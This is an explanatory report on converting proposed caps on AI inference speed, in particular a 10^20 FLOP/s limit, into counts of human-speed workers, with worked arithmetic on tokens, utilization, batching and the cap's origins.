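# Converting inference FLOP per second limits into equivalent human-speed workers

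## What a limit on operations per second limits, and what counts as a human-speed worker

An inference rate cap is a legal limit on how many arithmetic operations per second an AI system may perform while it runs. The best-known proposal sets it at 10^20. A lawmaker can't tell from this number how much the system could get done, so people who argue about such caps convert it into an equivalent number of people thinking or working at human speed.

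Converting a limit on operations per second into human-speed workers takes two steps, each with its own conversion rate. The first converts operations into text, since a language model uses a roughly known number of operations for each piece of text it writes. The second converts text into people, since the text a model writes while working through a problem is the nearest thing it has to a person's train of thought. Published estimates differ mostly because they use different rates or count different things in the final result.

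### Operations, tokens and parameters

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A multiplication followed by an addition, the step that neural networks repeat most, counts as two. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) points out that writers use "compute" for both the amount and the speed, which causes confusion. The difference is large for a law, because a cap on FLOP limits the total computation that goes into a system, while a cap on FLOP/s limits only how fast the system computes and lets its owner run it for as long as they like. A system running at a steady 10^17 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year.

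The precision of the numbers also matters, because chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which proposes the 10^20 figure, says that speed can vary by a factor of ten or more with precision and chip design, and suggests 16-bit operations as the standard.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The output comes in tokens, units of text of about three quarters of an English word. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated in October 2025 that about 44% of OpenAI's computing capacity went to inference.

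A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion of them but uses only 37 billion, its active parameters, for any one token, according to the guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026). Each active parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing a token takes roughly twice as many FLOP as there are active parameters, or 74 billion for DeepSeek-V3. The other 634 billion parameters take up memory but require no arithmetic for that token. This estimate is too low for very long texts, because the model must also relate each new token to all the tokens before it. At a million tokens, according to the guide, this takes more arithmetic than the parameters do, even in models with a trillion parameters.

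### Peak capacity and achieved throughput

Chip makers advertise peak capacity, the FLOP/s a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every tick of its clock. For Nvidia's H100 the reference page *peak FLOPS* works the figure out from the parts. The chip has 528 matrix units, each of which does 1,024 FLOP per tick, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, which makes 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Rounded to 10^15 FLOP/s, this is one H100 equivalent, the unit in which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports the computing power of the leading developers. (Nvidia also quotes double the figure, for a mode in which two of every four values are zero. The chip does no extra arithmetic in that mode; it skips the zeros.)

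No cluster gets near its peak when it runs a language model. Achieved throughput is the useful model computation that the cluster really performs each second, and utilization is achieved throughput divided by peak capacity:

utilization = FLOP per token × tokens per second / peak FLOP/s

*Understanding FLOPs, MFU, and Computational Efficiency in LLM Training* gives the same ratio for training. In inference, an H100 that generates 1,000 tokens per second with a model that uses 10^11 FLOP per token does 10^14 useful FLOP/s, a utilization of 10%. Epoch AI assumed a utilization between 5% and 30% for OpenAI's inference.

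These figures are low because the chip has to fetch the active weights from memory to write a token, and its arithmetic units sit idle while the weights arrive. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* calls low utilization natural at this stage for that reason. Operators can reduce this idle time by writing tokens for many users at once, so that one fetch serves them all, but then each user waits longer for the next token. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this trade-off between the speed of a single stream and the cost of a token.

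Generating tokens faster for each request can greatly reduce a machine's total output. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports results that the benchmarking body MLCommons published in November 2026 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. With 1,536 requests running together, the rack generated 48,929 tokens per second, or 31.9 per request. With five requests, the same class of machine generated 160.9 tokens per second per request, but only 804 in total. Each request ran about five times faster, while total output fell by a factor of about 60. If both tests used the same model, utilization fell by about the same factor as total output.

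A cap on peak capacity and a cap on achieved operations have different effects, even if both set the same number. Aguirre's text allows either reading. One appendix defines the regulated rate as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs, which seems to mean achieved operations. But the same appendix then approximates the rate by the total speed of the cluster, and a footnote equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, which is correct only at peak. At 10% utilization, a cap on achieved operations permits ten times as many workers as the same cap on peak capacity.

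An inspector can enforce a peak rule by counting chips, but operators can get more work from the same chips. SemiAnalysis reports that an AMD chip running one of DeepSeek's models produced 110 times as many tokens after 26 days of software work, presumably from a very poor start. Newer hardware also does more work per peak FLOP/s, because designers keep improving memory and the links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that accounts for both. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) uses that index and finds that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which is about 1.8 times as much output per peak FLOP/s as a year earlier. A cap on achieved operations would prevent operators from raising output this way, but the regulator would need a meter inside the data center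 and a rule on whether to count all the operations a chip performs or only the ones the model strictly needs.

Aguirre's definition counts every computation that could have changed a given output, so a thousand copies of a model that read one another's messages make up one system. On a strict reading, copies that each talk to a different user are separate systems, although using the whole cluster's speed as a shortcut would count them as one. The conversion below assigns the entire cap to one system.

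### The formula

The conversion fits on one line:

N = C × u / (f × r × m)

N is the number of people's worth of thinking or work happening at any moment. C is the cap in FLOP/s, u is the utilization, f is the FLOP per token, and r is the pace of human thought in tokens per second. The token multiplier, m, is the number of tokens an AI uses on a task divided by the number a person would think while doing it.

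Suppose the cap is 10^17 FLOP/s of peak capacity, a thousandth of the proposed figure and about 100 H100 equivalents. The other inputs are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. At a utilization, u, of 10%, the cluster does 10^16 useful operations per second. (If the law counts achieved operations, the count already excludes unused capacity, so u is 1.) A model that uses 10^11 FLOP per token then produces 100,000 tokens per second. If a person thinks at 10 tokens per second, the cluster keeps pace with 10,000 people thinking.

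An AI that keeps pace with human thought may still take longer than a person to finish a task. It may reason at length, check its answer, find it wrong and start over, where a practiced person would have seen the solution at once. If it needs 10 tokens for every one that a person would have thought, the multiplier m is 10, and the 10,000 streams do the work of 1,000 people. The multiplier can also be below 1. Epoch AI gives translation as an example of a task on which GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

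Errors in the inputs compound because the formula multiplies and divides them. If the estimates of u, f, r and m are each off by a factor of three, and all the errors push the result the same way, the result is off by a factor of 81. The number of workers possible under a given cap also depends on the model. An operator who switches to a model with half the active parameters gets twice as many tokens under the same limit, while one who chooses a larger, more capable model gets fewer.

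Published conversions often leave factors out, which amounts to setting them to 1. In a footnote, Aguirre multiplies f by r to get the FLOP/s that one human-speed stream of text requires, but includes no multiplier there. Epoch AI divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by 240,000, the number a person would think in eight hours at 380 words per minute. Its second estimate, based on the tokens GPT-5 needs for programming tasks that take a person an hour, does include a multiplier.

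### Thinkers, copies and worker equivalents

The word "worker" covers several units in this literature, and they are far enough apart to spoil a comparison.

A human-speed thinker is one continuous stream of AI output at the pace of one person's thought. The formula gives the number of these thinkers when m is 1. Each thinker runs around the clock, so it completes the equivalent of three eight-hour workdays every 24 hours, or 4.2 forty-hour workweeks in a 168-hour week.

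A copy is one running instance of a model, whatever its speed. One copy at 50 times human speed counts as 50 thinkers, because it produces as much as 50 copies at human speed. But the fast copy can finish a long chain of dependent steps in a fiftieth of the time the 50 slower copies would need, because they can't split the chain among themselves. Running each copy faster also reduces the total output of the same hardware. If a person thinks at 10 tokens per second, the rack in the MLCommons results supplied about 4,900 thinkers when it ran 1,536 copies, and about 80 when it ran five faster ones.

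A worker equivalent is the AI computation needed to do what one person does in an eight-hour working day. Counting worker equivalents requires applying both the multiplier and a factor of three, because AI can run 24 hours a day. The toy cluster example shows how much the counts vary.

| What one counts | The toy cluster (10^17 FLOP/s peak) |
|---|---|
| Copies, each at 50 times human speed | 200 |
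| Human-speed thinkers (m = 1) | 10,000 |
| People's worth of work at any moment (m = 10) | 1,000 |
| Worker equivalents, in eight-hour days per day | 3,000 |
| Full-time employees, in forty-hour weeks per week | 4,200 |

All five rows describe the same chips running the same model. Someone could give the figure as 200 to make the cap sound harmless, or as 10,000 to make it sound alarming, without making an arithmetic error.

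Recent publications add their own units. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session of a model. They estimate that the chips producible from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents on an efficient model, matching the hours of 8 billion full-time workers. The ratio of workers to agents is the 4.2 from above. Their agents are copies, and the conversion covers only hours; they note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of the work varies. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday in its research teams by mid-August 2026.

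Hours are an unreliable measure of work for an agent that spends much of its time waiting. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) cites Anthropic's study of its own staff, which found that an agent is idle for 80% of an interactive session while it waits for a person to reply, leaving twelve minutes of activity per hour. A count based on tokens avoids this problem because an idle agent generates no tokens.

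The units in the table do not measure what the AI can do. "Equivalent" means equivalent on tasks the AI can complete, a condition Epoch AI attached to its estimate that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers. On a task the model cannot do, a million copies may be worth nothing. There are fewer such tasks than there used to be, but some remain. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. This does not make each copy worth 65% of an employee, because a report that is two-thirds right may be useless until someone fixes it.

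Another method divides the system's achieved FLOP/s by an estimate of the FLOP/s that would suffice to do what a human brain does. This estimate replaces the product f × r × m in the formula, so the method doesn't use tokens at all. Its advantage is that the result doesn't depend on how today's models are built. That is also its drawback, because a cap applies to real models, which may need far more or far less computation than a brain for the same work.

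Epoch AI compared the two methods. It divided OpenAI's estimated 10^25 FLOP per day by 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain and got about 100,000 workers. It described this as around 500 times fewer than its own estimate, but that estimate was 7 million, which is only 70 times as many. Also, the 7 million are workers with an eight-hour day, while the 100,000 are brains running day and night. Converting the 100,000 to eight-hour workers gives about 350,000, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

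## Where the 10^20 FLOP/s limit comes from

Anthony Aguirre proposed the 10^20 FLOP/s limit in a March 2025 essay. He is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, but the essay gives his own views and not the institute's official position. Earlier versions of the essay set the limit at 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly the computation he thought a model needs to keep pace with one person. That estimate is about a thousand times too high because he took a mislabeled number from a leaked account of GPT-4.

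### The proposal of March 2025

Aguirre wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and to manage artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he asks every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems to impose hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any model output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate of computation. These are starting values, "adjustable as appropriate". A new international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could lower them to make up for better algorithms or raise them if it judged that to be safe.

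A model that exceeds either limit would fall into the highest of Aguirre's five risk tiers and stay prohibited until governments agree to lift the cap. Developers would also have to report any model above the much lower thresholds of 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, at first with good-faith quarterly estimates and later with cryptographic proof attached to each output. A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Aguirre estimates that about 100 Nvidia B200s, worth some $5 million, would reach this threshold. (His estimate implies that a B200 is ten times as fast as an H100, presumably at a lower precision than the 16 bits he recommends.) Developers could avoid strict liability, under which they pay for harm even without fault, by staying below a threshold of at most a tenth of the caps, or 10^19 FLOP/s for the rate.

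In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre defines Output Compute as all the computation that could have changed an output, including training the model and preparing its data. If another AI's output went into any of this, the computation behind that output counts too, and so on back to a point where a person significantly changed the input. The cap applies to the Inference Compute Rate, which is how fast Output Compute grows from one output to the next. Suppose one output has 10^26 FLOP behind it, nearly all from training, and the next output, two seconds later, has 2 × 10^20 FLOP more. Both totals include the training, so it cancels out and the rate is 10^20 FLOP/s, exactly at the cap.

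Under this definition, a system that builds on its own earlier outputs without a person stepping in keeps adding to its Output Compute. Running at the rate cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, it would reach the 10^27 FLOP cap in 10^7 seconds (116 days), or sooner once its training compute is included. A strict regulator could stop the system at that point, although the rate cap alone would let it run indefinitely. How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change by a person, which the definition doesn't specify.

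Aguirre calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk, but he justifies the caps on the grounds that regulators can measure and verify it, which makes it a "hard backstop". He thinks the caps would probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence, though they might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. He thinks a computation limit, "unless it is quite low", is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt civilization, so he relies on liability and licensing for that. He never offered 10^20 FLOP/s as a level below which AI is safe, so showing that it could run a dangerous number of AI workers would not refute him.

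He also expects any fixed limit to become less effective over time. In a footnote, he cites a study of image recognition which found that the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved as fast, he writes, a computation limit would not be useful for very long. At that pace, a regulator who wanted to keep capability constant would have to lower the cap from 10^20 to 10^16 FLOP/s over ten years.

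### From 10^16 to 10^20

The proposed rate limit started at 10^16 FLOP/s. The essay first appeared in November 2023 under the title *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. An edition dated February 2024 uses letters for both limits, N for the total and M for the rate, but a footnote includes some trial numbers. It puts a gaming graphics card a factor of thirty below "an inference-speed cutoff at 10 petaFLOP/s", which is 10^16 FLOP/s. The September 2024 revision replaces the letters with figures and uses 10 petaFLOP/s throughout, but six months later the rate limit was 10^20 FLOP/s.

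| | February 2024 | September 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on total computation | N (illustrated with 10^25 FLOP) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Limit on the inference rate | M (illustrated with 10^16 FLOP/s) | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Clusters need permission to compute from | M | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Time to reach the total at the maximum rate | 32 years | 32 years | 116 days |

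The limit on total computation rose by a factor of 100 and the limit on the rate by a factor of 10,000. Aguirre briefly explains the new total, saying that 10^27 FLOP is more than anyone had used to train a model at the time and that a larger or smaller number might prove better as people learn how capability grows with computation. Neither the provisions nor the appendixes give a reason for 10^20, and the rationale printed under the two caps covers only total computation.

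The old figure was based on estimates that roughly agreed, though perhaps by coincidence. He estimated that a model needed 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person does. He noted that rough estimates of the brain's computing power fall in the same range, and that 10^16 FLOP/s sustained for 30 years comes to about 10^25 FLOP, the computation that went into GPT-4. The early limits therefore corresponded roughly to one human mind and what it learns in half a lifetime. He also wanted the most powerful and general components of AI to run at near human speed, because people cannot meaningfully supervise a system that runs dramatically faster than they do.

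The first versions of the caps were meant to prevent all AI that is generally better than people, but the March 2025 version uses them against superintelligence and leaves AGI to other rules. It also caps the rate of a whole AI system, which may consist of many connected networks and other software, whereas the February 2024 version capped the rate of "a given neural network". Both changes are reasons for a higher limit, but neither leads to 10^20 specifically.

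The old cap of 10^16 FLOP/s, if applied to peak capacity, would also have outlawed the machines OpenAI was already using to run GPT-4, a model Aguirre considered acceptable. According to the leaked account of GPT-4, it ran on clusters of 128 Nvidia A100 chips. Each chip has a peak of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so one cluster had a peak of about 3.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

The last row of the table suggests a possible origin for the new figure. In March 2025, the ratio of total training compute to speed is the same for the caps (10^27 FLOP to 10^20 FLOP/s) and the reporting thresholds (10^25 FLOP to 10^18 FLOP/s). Aguirre remarks that a cluster running at the reporting threshold for speed would reach the training threshold after several months. He may have chosen the training cap first and then picked the speed of a cluster that would reach it in a few months. If so, 10^20 FLOP/s is the speed of a cluster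 for training the largest permitted model and is unrelated to a number of human-speed thinkers. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and round numbers easily produce such patterns.

Another possible source is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. It required companies to report large computing clusters to the US government, including their location and total capacity. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, this requirement applied to machines in one data center, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

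The order used the same number for a different kind of rule. Crossing its threshold triggered a reporting requirement, while crossing Aguirre's would be illegal. The order also counted the peak capacity of a cluster meant for training, regardless of how the owner used it, while Aguirre's cap applies to the computation behind a running system's outputs. He cites the order for its reporting duties and its 10^26 FLOP threshold for models, but not for its cluster threshold, and he sets his own reporting threshold a hundred times lower. He may well have had the figure in mind, since people who work on AI policy knew the order well. But even if he borrowed it, that would not explain why a threshold for reporting should also be the point at which AI becomes too dangerous to run.

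### The estimate for one human-speed stream

The early cap was based on the estimate of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s per human-speed stream of text, a version of which still appears in *Keep the Future Human*. A footnote there puts GPT-4 at 560 TFLOP per token (1 TFLOP is 10^12 FLOP) and human thought at around 7 tokens per second, or about 315 words per minute. Multiplying the two gives 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which Aguirre writes as about 3 × 10^15.

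The 560 TFLOP figure goes back to a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis by Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. The report was for paying subscribers, but its details were on Twitter and Pastebin within a day, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). Thompson (2023), in *GPT-4*, reproduces the leaked summary. It describes a model with 16 blocks, called experts, of about 111 billion parameters each, and another 55 billion parameters that every token uses. Each token passes through two experts, so it uses 277 billion parameters, which the summary rounds to 280 billion. The summary gives the compute needed to generate one token as "~560 TFLOPs".

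The figure of 560 TFLOP is a thousand times too large, evidently because someone wrote the wrong prefix. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, 280 billion parameters need 560 billion FLOP, or 560 GFLOP. The same error appears in the summary, which gives 3,700 TFLOP for a model that uses all 1.8 trillion parameters for every token, when the same rule gives 3.6 TFLOP.

The summary's training figures confirm the correction. OpenAI reportedly used 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or 1.65 × 10^12 FLOP per token. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, because training also involves calculating how to adjust the model's parameters. Generating a token therefore takes about 550 gigaFLOP. If each token took 560 teraFLOP, running the training text through the model once would have taken about 340 times the computation reported for the entire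 training.

The price also suggests that a token took less than 560 teraFLOP. Patel and Wong report that OpenAI charged $0.06 per 1,000 tokens at the time. If a token took 560 teraFLOP, a cluster of 128 A100s could generate at most 69 tokens per second, even at its theoretical peak, and would earn about $15 an hour. The chips alone would cost $128 an hour at $1 per chip-hour, the rate assumed for training in the leaked summary.

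The number of active parameters is still hearsay. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, also puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters in total, but that total doesn't show how many of them each token uses. An error in the active count would hardly matter next to a factor of a thousand. Even if every token used all 1.8 trillion parameters, each would require 3.6 teraFLOP, still more than 150 times below the figure in the footnote.

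With the correct unit prefix, GPT-4 needed about 4 × 10^12 useful FLOP/s to write at 7 tokens per second. Hardware that achieves a tenth of its peak would need a peak capacity of about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s to do this. Aguirre estimated that his early cap of 10^16 FLOP/s left room for one to ten human-speed streams. It would have allowed about 250 if the law counted peak capacity and 2,500 if it counted achieved operations. The corrected figure for GPT-4 also no longer matches the brain estimates he had in mind, which are hundreds or thousands of times higher.

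Aguirre adds in the footnote that greater efficiency has since lowered the requirement to as little as 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s for Llama 405B, a Meta model that performs about as well as GPT-4. He takes this figure from an Nvidia brochure. But Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, so it needs 810 gigaFLOP per token, more than GPT-4 does. At 7 tokens per second, that is 5.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a fiftieth of his figure.

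His lower figure probably measures the hardware capacity the model takes up rather than the arithmetic it performs. NVIDIA has published speeds for this model on a machine with eight H200 chips, which have about the same peak as H100s. With prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128, the machine generated 400 tokens per second. Dividing its peak of 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s by 400 and multiplying by 7 tokens per second gives 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s of capacity for each human-speed stream. With prompts of 32,768 tokens and answers of 2,048, the machine generated 231 tokens per second, which gives 2.4 × 10^14, close to what Aguirre reports. If his brochure used similar measurements, the apparent tenfold gain in efficiency comes from comparing a miscounted amount of arithmetic for one model with the hardware capacity that another takes up.

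These capacity figures are still useful because they include work that the simple count leaves out. In both tests, the machine read 16 tokens of prompt for each token it wrote. Prompt tokens also pass through the model, so the model processed 17 tokens for each one it wrote. An AI worker that reads long documents and writes short replies will have a similar overhead, and counting only its output tokens will greatly understate the compute it needs.

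Aguirre also remarks that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, need hundreds or thousands of times more computation. Most of that extra computation goes into additional tokens, and the computation per token stays about the same, so it belongs in the token multiplier, m, in the formula for worker equivalents. If m were 1,000, the corrected 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s would become 4 × 10^15, back inside his original range. His estimate could then be roughly right for one worker's output, because the prefix error that made it a thousand times too high would have canceled the multiplier he left out. But he compares reasoning models with a model that answers at once, while m compares the AI's tokens with a person's thinking. People also think before they answer, so m should be smaller than his remark suggests.

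## How much computation one token costs

Generating one token with the largest current models probably takes a few hundred billion FLOP of arithmetic. The hardware capacity used per token, the other quantity in Aguirre's comparison, is often ten times as much or more, because the model has to process a prompt before generating output and the chips are idle much of the time while data loads from memory.

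### The 2-FLOP rule and what it leaves out

The rule of two FLOP per active parameter comes from counting the operations in matrix multiplication. A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying the list by large matrices of weights. A matrix with 3 rows and 4 columns has 12 weights, and each of its 3 outputs is a sum of 4 products. That takes 12 multiplications and about 12 additions, or two operations per weight. The ratio is the same for larger matrices, and a forward pass uses each active weight once per token.

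The rule leaves out the arithmetic that relates a token to the ones before it, which takes place in a part of each layer called attention. The model holds two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. It multiplies the keys by a matching list for the current token to get a score for each earlier token, and then adds up the values in proportion to the scores. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the cost at:

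attention FLOP per token = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

Here d_k and d_v are the lengths of a key and a value, and the context length is the number of tokens the model looks back over. The factor of 2 again comes from one multiplication and one addition.

Suppose a model has 32 billion active parameters, 60 layers, 64 heads per layer, and keys and values of 128 numbers each. These figures roughly match Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every token of context then adds about 2 million FLOP to the computation needed for the next token.

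| Context length | Weights (billion FLOP) | Attention (billion FLOP) | Total (billion FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| 200,000 tokens | 64 | 393 | 457 |

At 5,000 tokens of context, the simple rule is 14% too low, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. At 200,000 tokens, it is too low by a factor of seven. The computation the rule leaves out equals the computation it counts at about 33,000 tokens, a length that a coding agent can easily exceed.

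Kimi K2.6 does more arithmetic than this when it writes. It stores its keys and values in compressed form and calculates directly with the compressed lists, which are longer than the keys and values of any single head. Epoch AI estimates that attention therefore takes three to four times as many FLOP, so a token written at 200,000 tokens of context would take well over a trillion FLOP. The designers accepted the extra arithmetic because compression greatly reduces how much the chips must read from memory, which is usually a tighter limit than arithmetic. A cap on achieved operations would give them a reason to reconsider that tradeoff.

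### Active parameters in current models

A dense model, such as Llama 405B, uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as GPT-4, a small network called a router picks a few groups of weights, called experts, in each layer for every token. More weights let a model store more of what it learned in training, but the arithmetic grows only with the experts that the router picks. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights per token, about 3%, and DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5%.

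The hardware savings are smaller than these percentages suggest. The next token may need different experts, so the operator has to keep every expert in memory, usually spread over many chips. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* points out that any delay in passing data between chips leaves them idle.

The table gives parameter counts for open models and estimates for closed ones. For three newer open models, it applies the 3% to 5.5% range to their total parameter counts. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion total parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion, and SemiAnalysis lists GLM 5.3 at 744 billion.

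| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token, by the 2-FLOP rule | Basis for the active count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 64 billion | published |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 74 billion | published |
| Llama 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 810 billion | published |
| GLM 5.3 | 744 billion | 24–41 billion | 50–80 billion | share of total |
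| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 50–90 billion | 100–180 billion | share of total |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 90–150 billion | 180–310 billion | share of total |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 560 billion | leak |
| GPT-5 | unknown | 50–300 billion | 100–600 billion | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-5.5 | unknown | about 120 billion | about 240 billion | price |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so the GPT-5.5 row is a rough inference from prices that Epoch AI compared in May 2026. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. If, as Epoch AI guesses, half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and Moonshot sells close to cost, a GPT-5.5 token costs about 3.75 times as much to produce as a Kimi K2.6 token. If that cost is proportional to active parameters, GPT-5.5 has about 120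 billion of them. Epoch AI concludes only that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5. Cost also depends on hardware, speed and prompt length, so the true number of active parameters could easily be half or twice this estimate.

Any such table goes out of date quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year.

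### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Epoch AI analyzes a typical request to Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The user sends 8,000 tokens and the model writes 1,000. The rack can perform up to 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 4-bit precision and read 576 terabytes per second from memory.

The model first processes the prompt, in a stage called prefill. All 8,000 tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process them in parallel. The chips read each weight from memory once and use it for every token that needs it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes this stage as one large matrix multiplication, with a row for each prompt token of each request. At the rack's peak speed, the arithmetic for one request takes about a millisecond.

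During prefill, the model stores the keys and values of every prompt token in the KV cache. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for this prompt.

Then the model generates its answer, a stage called decode. Each token depends on the one before it, so the model generates them one at a time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 forward passes. In every pass, the chips read the weights again, along with the growing cache, to produce one token of the answer.

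An H100 serving a single user uses very little of its computing capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so the chip can do 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations, or one operation per byte. The arithmetic units are therefore busy 1/295 of the time, a utilization of 0.3%. Storing the weights in 8 bits doesn't raise utilization, because the chip reads them twice as fast but also calculates twice as fast.

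Nvidia's H200 has the same processor and peak FLOP/s as the H100 but more and faster memory, so comparing the two roughly tests how much memory affects token output. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens as the H100 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its memory is only 1.4 times as fast, so the rest of the gain presumably comes from the extra memory capacity, which leaves room to serve more users at once.

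### Serving many users at once

Batching, or generating tokens for many users at once, reduces this waste. For a dense model on an H100, a batch of about 300 would in theory keep the arithmetic units busy. A mixture-of-experts model needs a far larger batch because each expert processes only some of the tokens. On the GB200 rack, reading all of Kimi K2.6's weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token, which uses only the active weights, takes less than a ten-thousandth of a millisecond. A pass would need nearly 10,000 tokens for the arithmetic to take as long as the reading.

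Even then, memory would be the limit, because each user has a separate cache and batching doesn't reduce the time needed to read it. With about 8,500 tokens of context, reading one user's cache takes around 0.5 microseconds per token written, and the arithmetic for that token takes around 0.3. Decode on its own therefore can't keep the arithmetic units busy more than about 60% of the time, however many users share the rack. The caches grow with context length, and at 128,000 tokens the caches of about 110 users are as large as the entire model.

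Prefill, unlike decode, requires a lot of arithmetic and little reading from memory. A server can therefore process new prompts on the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle, a technique called chunked prefill. In Epoch AI's model of the rack, total output then rises until there are about 870 simultaneous users. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and each additional user only slows down the others. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches this limit at 130 users.

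Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. Each accepted token saves one read of the main model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. However, the main model does more arithmetic per output token than the 2-FLOP rule implies, because it also processes the tokens it rejects.

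Large batches also delay the start of each answer. Nexithon Technologies reports that in the MLCommons test of Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, a tenth of requests waited more than nine seconds for their first token when 1,536 ran together, and more than 0.2 seconds when five ran together.

A regulator metering achieved operations would need to know the batch size, and may be able to check the figure that operators report. Cankaya found that rounding errors in a model's output usually change with the batch size and are otherwise reproducible. An inspector who knows the hardware and software could rerun a computation at the reported batch size and see whether the result matches exactly.

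### How much of the peak gets used

Epoch AI based its range of 5% to 30% for OpenAI's utilization partly on its own estimates for two open models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI measures utilization against a chip's peak FLOP per second at 4-bit precision, or at 8-bit precision if the chip doesn't support 4-bit.

Epoch AI compared its later model of a GB200 rack with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same architecture as K2.6. The idealized model predicted five times the measured speed on average, but it was closer for the runs with the highest output. The model fit the measurements best when it assumed that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and lose another 5 milliseconds per step to other delays. These corrections lowered the rack's predicted output on the 8,000-token request from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per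 second. The lower figure is an extrapolation, because no test run came close to using a full rack.

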